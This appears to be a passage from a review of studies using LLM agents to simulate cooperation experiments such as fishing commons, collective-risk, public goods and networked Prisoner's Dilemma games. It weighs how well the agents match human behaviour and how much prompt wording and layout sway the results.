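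Newer models do not always succeed among equals either. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight models in a version of GovSim where each agent needs seven fish a round and starves if its savings run out. The five agents together need 35 fish and the lake can supply 50, but only 52.5% of runs lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving.

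Rehm also let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. This raised the figure to 75%, although the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake could feed only four agents, laws hardly helped. The agents often proposed excluding a member but usually voted these proposals down.

The vote depended heavily on how the software presented the law. In a replay with a fixed law, 8% of votes were in favour when a preview named the agent who would have to leave, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Human voters may also be reluctant to expel a named neighbour, but Rehm had no human votes for comparison. An official who used such agents to predict a vote on fishing licences would not know whether the result came from the law or from how the ballot presented it.

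### A target to reach or everything to lose

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game to study climate protection, now known as the collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with a probability that the players know in advance.

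An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. The expected payoff per player is:

| Risk of catastrophe | Everyone contributes 20 | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 4 |

At a risk of 90%, the group does much better by reaching the target, but each player would prefer that the others contribute. If the other five contribute 24 units each, the sixth can keep all 40. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep only 4. When the risk is 10%, players who care only about their average payoff should contribute nothing.

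People do respond to the risk. In the 2008 experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of LLM agents play the same game. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero, and four also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect. Very cautious players might contribute when there is a risk, since a sure 20 units can be worth more to them than a 90% chance of 40, but caution doesn't explain contributing at zero risk.

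The researchers then replaced loaded words such as "disaster" with neutral ones and told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player:

| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
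| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to an equal share at 90% risk. When asked separately, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly identified which choice paid more at each risk level, but they kept contributing the same amount. An agent's correct answer about a dilemma is therefore a poor guide to how it will act in that dilemma.

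Suppose a government wanted to know whether stronger warnings about climate change would increase cooperation. Simulations with most of these models would suggest that warnings make no difference, although the risk strongly affected Milinski's groups. Huynh and colleagues neither asked the agents to imitate people nor gave them characters. A simulation designed to imitate people might do better, but its results would have to be compared with people's behaviour to show this.

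### When the agents are the real players

Huynh and colleagues were interested in agents that act on people's behalf, for example when several companies' software shares the same computers. Simulations of such agents, like those of pricing programs, should match the models, instructions and incentives in actual use, but the agents don't need to resemble people.

Mixing models matters in this case. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. The Gemini agents contributed no more than an equal share, so the group fell 2 units short.

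Group size matters too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write selfish and public-spirited strategies as code. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly.

The public goods game, one of three games the researchers used, shows part of the reason. Each dollar contributed is doubled and split equally, so the contributor gets back 50 cents in a group of four but only 3 cents in a group of 64. The result depends on users copying each other's settings, and the researchers describe where such pressure leads but do not predict how quickly.

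### A game with little written about it

If a model plays a famous game as people do, it may only be reproducing its training data, because games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game appear in many textbooks and papers. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) therefore uses Port of Mars, a fairly new game with a small literature.

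Five players live in a settlement on Mars. Each round they divide their time between maintaining shared infrastructure and collecting resources that they can turn into points. "Dirty cards" bring a player points but damage the infrastructure, and random events can damage it further. If the infrastructure fails completely, the game ends and everyone loses.

The researchers started from four proposed tests of whether a model represents people faithfully:

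- Readers cannot tell its text from human text.
- Readers can infer a character's background from its responses.
- Its behaviour follows naturally from the character description.
- Differences between groups match those found among people.

They could run only the last two because they had no transcripts of human games and had not arranged for people to judge the model's responses.

Agents described as selfish spent about a fifth as much time on the infrastructure as cooperative ones and played dirty cards more than twice as often. This confirms that the model follows a character description, but it involves no human data. For the comparison with people, the researchers used an earlier experiment that had sorted players into four cultural groups by questionnaire. They gave the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a short description of each group. The table shows how often players used a dirty card when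 they had one:

| Cultural group | Language model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 15% | 14.3% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 13% | 14% |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 7% | 11.5% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 4% | 8% |

The order is the same, which Slumbers and colleagues count as a success. However, individualists were told in their descriptions to value personal achievement and communitarians to put the community first, so it was predictable that individualists would use more dirty cards. Given that, the order within both pairs would be right by chance one time in four.

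The model also exaggerated the differences between groups, with a gap of 11 percentage points between the highest and lowest for the agents and about 6 for people. Communitarian agents spent roughly twice as much time on the infrastructure as individualist ones, while the human groups did not differ significantly. In further games, where the agents differed in how much they cared about others, the settlement survived 81% of the time, significantly more often than in recent games with people.

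Slumbers and colleagues then used the agents to study leadership. Averaged over the different leaders, the settlement survived in about 83% of games when everyone knew who the leader was, and in about 67% when only the leader or only the others knew. They see this as support for research on the benefits of a recognised leader. But the settlement also survived in 81% of games with no leader, so the results are mainly evidence that unclear leadership does harm. Nobody has shown that the agents respond to leaders as people do, since the comparison with human play did not include leadership.

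### The right trend from the wrong individuals

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM agents with people in a much larger experiment, in which more than 600 people at a time played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In one version, 625 players were placed on a regular grid with four neighbours each. In another, players had between two and 16 neighbours. Control versions reshuffled the neighbours every round.

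The researchers ran nine open models in the same networks. They labelled the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. The models differed widely, and Llama 4 came closest to the human cooperation rate on the grid. The researchers chose it for that reason, which was a form of calibration, so its match with that particular average is not an independent test.

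Like people, the Llama agents cooperated less after the first rounds and then settled at a fairly steady level. Their individual behaviour was less realistic. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points:

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
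| Uneven network | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

In three of the four versions, the agents behaved much more alike than people did. Their behaviour varied realistically in the uneven network, but perhaps only because they had different numbers of neighbours. Even there, simulated players who all cooperated at random with the same probability matched the range of human behaviour better than the language model did. The random players had an advantage because the researchers had set their probability to the human average.

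On the grid, agents that had just defected reacted to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players made some statistics more realistic but did not correct this reaction.

Other models do not reproduce the decline in people's contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes with people in a ten-round public goods game. People began by contributing about half of their money and gradually gave less, whereas the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the variety of contributions. But Teo argues that this adds noise around a single way of playing, whereas people's contributions vary because they reason differently from one another.

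The choice of model can matter more than any other design choice. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between developers explained more of this variation than model size or generation did. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), none of five small open models matched the human cooperation rate over 100 rounds.

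### Why individual behaviour matters for an intervention

Suppose an authority pays a bonus to everyone who cooperates in at least half of the rounds. To budget for it, the authority needs to know how many players already do so. If individual cooperation rates on the grid follow a bell curve, the averages and spreads in the table imply that about 22% of people (137 of 625) would qualify, compared with about 0.1% of the Llama agents (one agent). The simulation would therefore underestimate the initial cost of the bonus by a factor of more than 100, even though the two averages are less than eight points apart.

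Reactions to neighbours matter once behaviour begins to change, as in the earlier example with ten players. Suppose a campaign directly raises everyone's chance of cooperating by 10 percentage points, and that each further point of cooperation among a person's neighbours changes that person's own chance by s points. The total long-run effect is

total effect = 10 / (1 − s)

For example, if s is 0.3, people encourage each other and the effect grows to about 14 points. If s is −0.3, they take advantage of each other's cooperation and the effect shrinks to about 8 points.

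Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that matching the overall trend may be enough to forecast a total under conditions close to the original experiment. They argue that predicting the effect of an intervention also requires realistic differences between individuals and realistic decision rules.

### Changing only the layout of a character description

A simulated effect can also come from details unrelated to the intervention. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Ye and colleagues, changing the layout shifted cooperation by 76 percentage points.

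When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, with 30 runs per condition, agents whose character description was a bulleted list cooperated less often than those with the same description in prose. The largest gap between the two formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

The effect was even larger against a program that always cooperates. In this version of the game, cooperating with it earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.00 points more a round when the description was a table than when it was prose, the largest difference possible. It must therefore have cooperated in nearly every round with the prose and in almost none with the table. With the list, it averaged 1.46 points less than with the table, which means it cooperated about 73% of the time.

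Some details mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, but changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds usually shifted it by less than 10 points. Researchers cannot tell in advance which details will matter for a given model, so they have to test them.

In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 20 units under every rewording that did not state its goal. It would easily pass an audit of those wordings, but it also contributed 20 units when there was no risk.

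### Matching the evidence to the claim

Ye and colleagues want the strictness of an audit to depend on what researchers conclude from a simulation. They distinguish exploration, claims about mechanisms and claims about public policy. Applied to meetings between fishing crews, their scheme looks like this:

| Use of the simulation | Example of a claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Meetings might help crews limit their catch. | The result does not depend on one prompt, one random seed or one model. |
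| Mechanism | Meetings work because crews learn whom to trust. | The result also survives changes to the agents' descriptions and memory, the way they interact, the environment and the measure of success. |
| Public policy | Compulsory monthly meetings will increase fish stocks. | The result survives the strictest audit, because officials may treat it as a forecast. |

A claim about LLM agents in general also needs tests on several families of models. Some changes to the simulation should affect the result. If meetings help only in small fisheries, for example, researchers can limit the claim to those. But if meetings help only when the prompt contains a bulleted list, the result comes from the software rather than anything about fishing.

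GovSim supports the exploratory claim reasonably well, since communication reduced overuse across its experiments. It does not support the claim about compulsory meetings, which also requires evidence that real crews talk and respond like the agents.

Other researchers doubt that even a strict audit could justify a policy forecast. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2026), Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues review 74 recent studies and conclude that current methods cannot support precise estimates of a policy's impact from unconstrained language models. They see more value in using the models for training games, where a believable character is enough, and for exploring hypotheses. When the goal is explanation, they recommend using the language model only for limited decisions inside a conventional agent-based model.

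A conventional program can prevent some errors, for example by tracking the fish so that an agent cannot catch more than the lake contains. But Taillandier and colleagues warn that a rigorous environment can make agents' unproven behaviour look more credible than it is. A similar concern applies to RICE-N, which uses reinforcement learning instead of language models, because its economy is fitted to data but its bargaining is not.

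According to a review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, as summarised by Ye and colleagues, the main attraction of LLM agents is that they may behave more realistically than hand-written ones, but they also add cultural biases, random variation, sensitivity to wording and the effects of training a model to be helpful. Their inner workings are also hard to inspect, whereas a critic of an older agent-based model could read the rule that made an agent cooperate.

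### Repeating known experiments before predicting new ones

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) proposes that researchers first add components to an LLM agent until it reproduces the results of published experiments, then use the agent to predict the results of new ones. Each component is an extra question that the model, here GPT-4o, answers before it acts.

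The first test was an experiment on punishment. An observer sees a player refuse to share $10 and can pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. Another participant then decides how much money to entrust to the observer. People entrusted more to observers who had punished, and those observers did return a larger share.

The simplest agents punished every time, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. Adding character descriptions produced some variety, but the agents trusted punishers more than non-punishers only after the researchers also had them consider what kind of person their partner was. They then entrusted 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to non-punishers, while people had entrusted 62% and 45%. The agents were still too alike. The standard deviation of the amounts sent to punishers was 13 percentage points for agents and 37 for people.

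The second test was a public goods game in which players could gossip about each other and, in one version, vote to exclude someone for a round. Cross and colleagues looked for six effects that the original study had found in people. The agents from the punishment experiment reproduced three. Adding a question about the best long-term strategy raised this to five, but adding a question about emotions did not help. The agents still did not reproduce the sixth effect, a decline in contributions when players could gossip but not exclude anyone.

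The researchers kept adding components until the known effects appeared, so this stage is closer to calibration than to validation. The punishment results are a partial exception, because the agents with the strategy question still reproduced them. The standard for success was also lenient. An effect only had to go in the right direction and be statistically significant, and even a tiny effect can become significant if researchers run enough simulated games. The original experiments date from 2014 and 2016, so GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of them, a problem that Slumbers and colleagues tried to avoid with Port of Mars.

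The new predictions are a better test. In the simulation, 65% of observers punished selfishness when others would learn of their decision, and 49% did so when it stayed private. Cross and colleagues conclude that reputation explains some of the punishment, but less than half. They also predict that a discussion before each round would raise group contributions from 35.8 to 38.2 points, out of a possible 40, in the game with gossip and exclusion.

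Cross and colleagues did not test either prediction on people, which they say would be the most immediate way to strengthen the work. Koster and colleagues did test predictions from their virtual players on people.

A fairly small experiment could check the punishment prediction. With 200 people making public decisions and 200 making private ones, it would have about a 90% chance of detecting a drop in punishment from 65% to 49%. A drop of the predicted size would be some evidence that the agents respond to publicity as people do. Finding some private punishment would add little evidence, because earlier research had already suggested that people punish in private too. To be useful for public policy, the agents would also have to predict the effect of a rule whose outcome nobody could have guessed from the literature.
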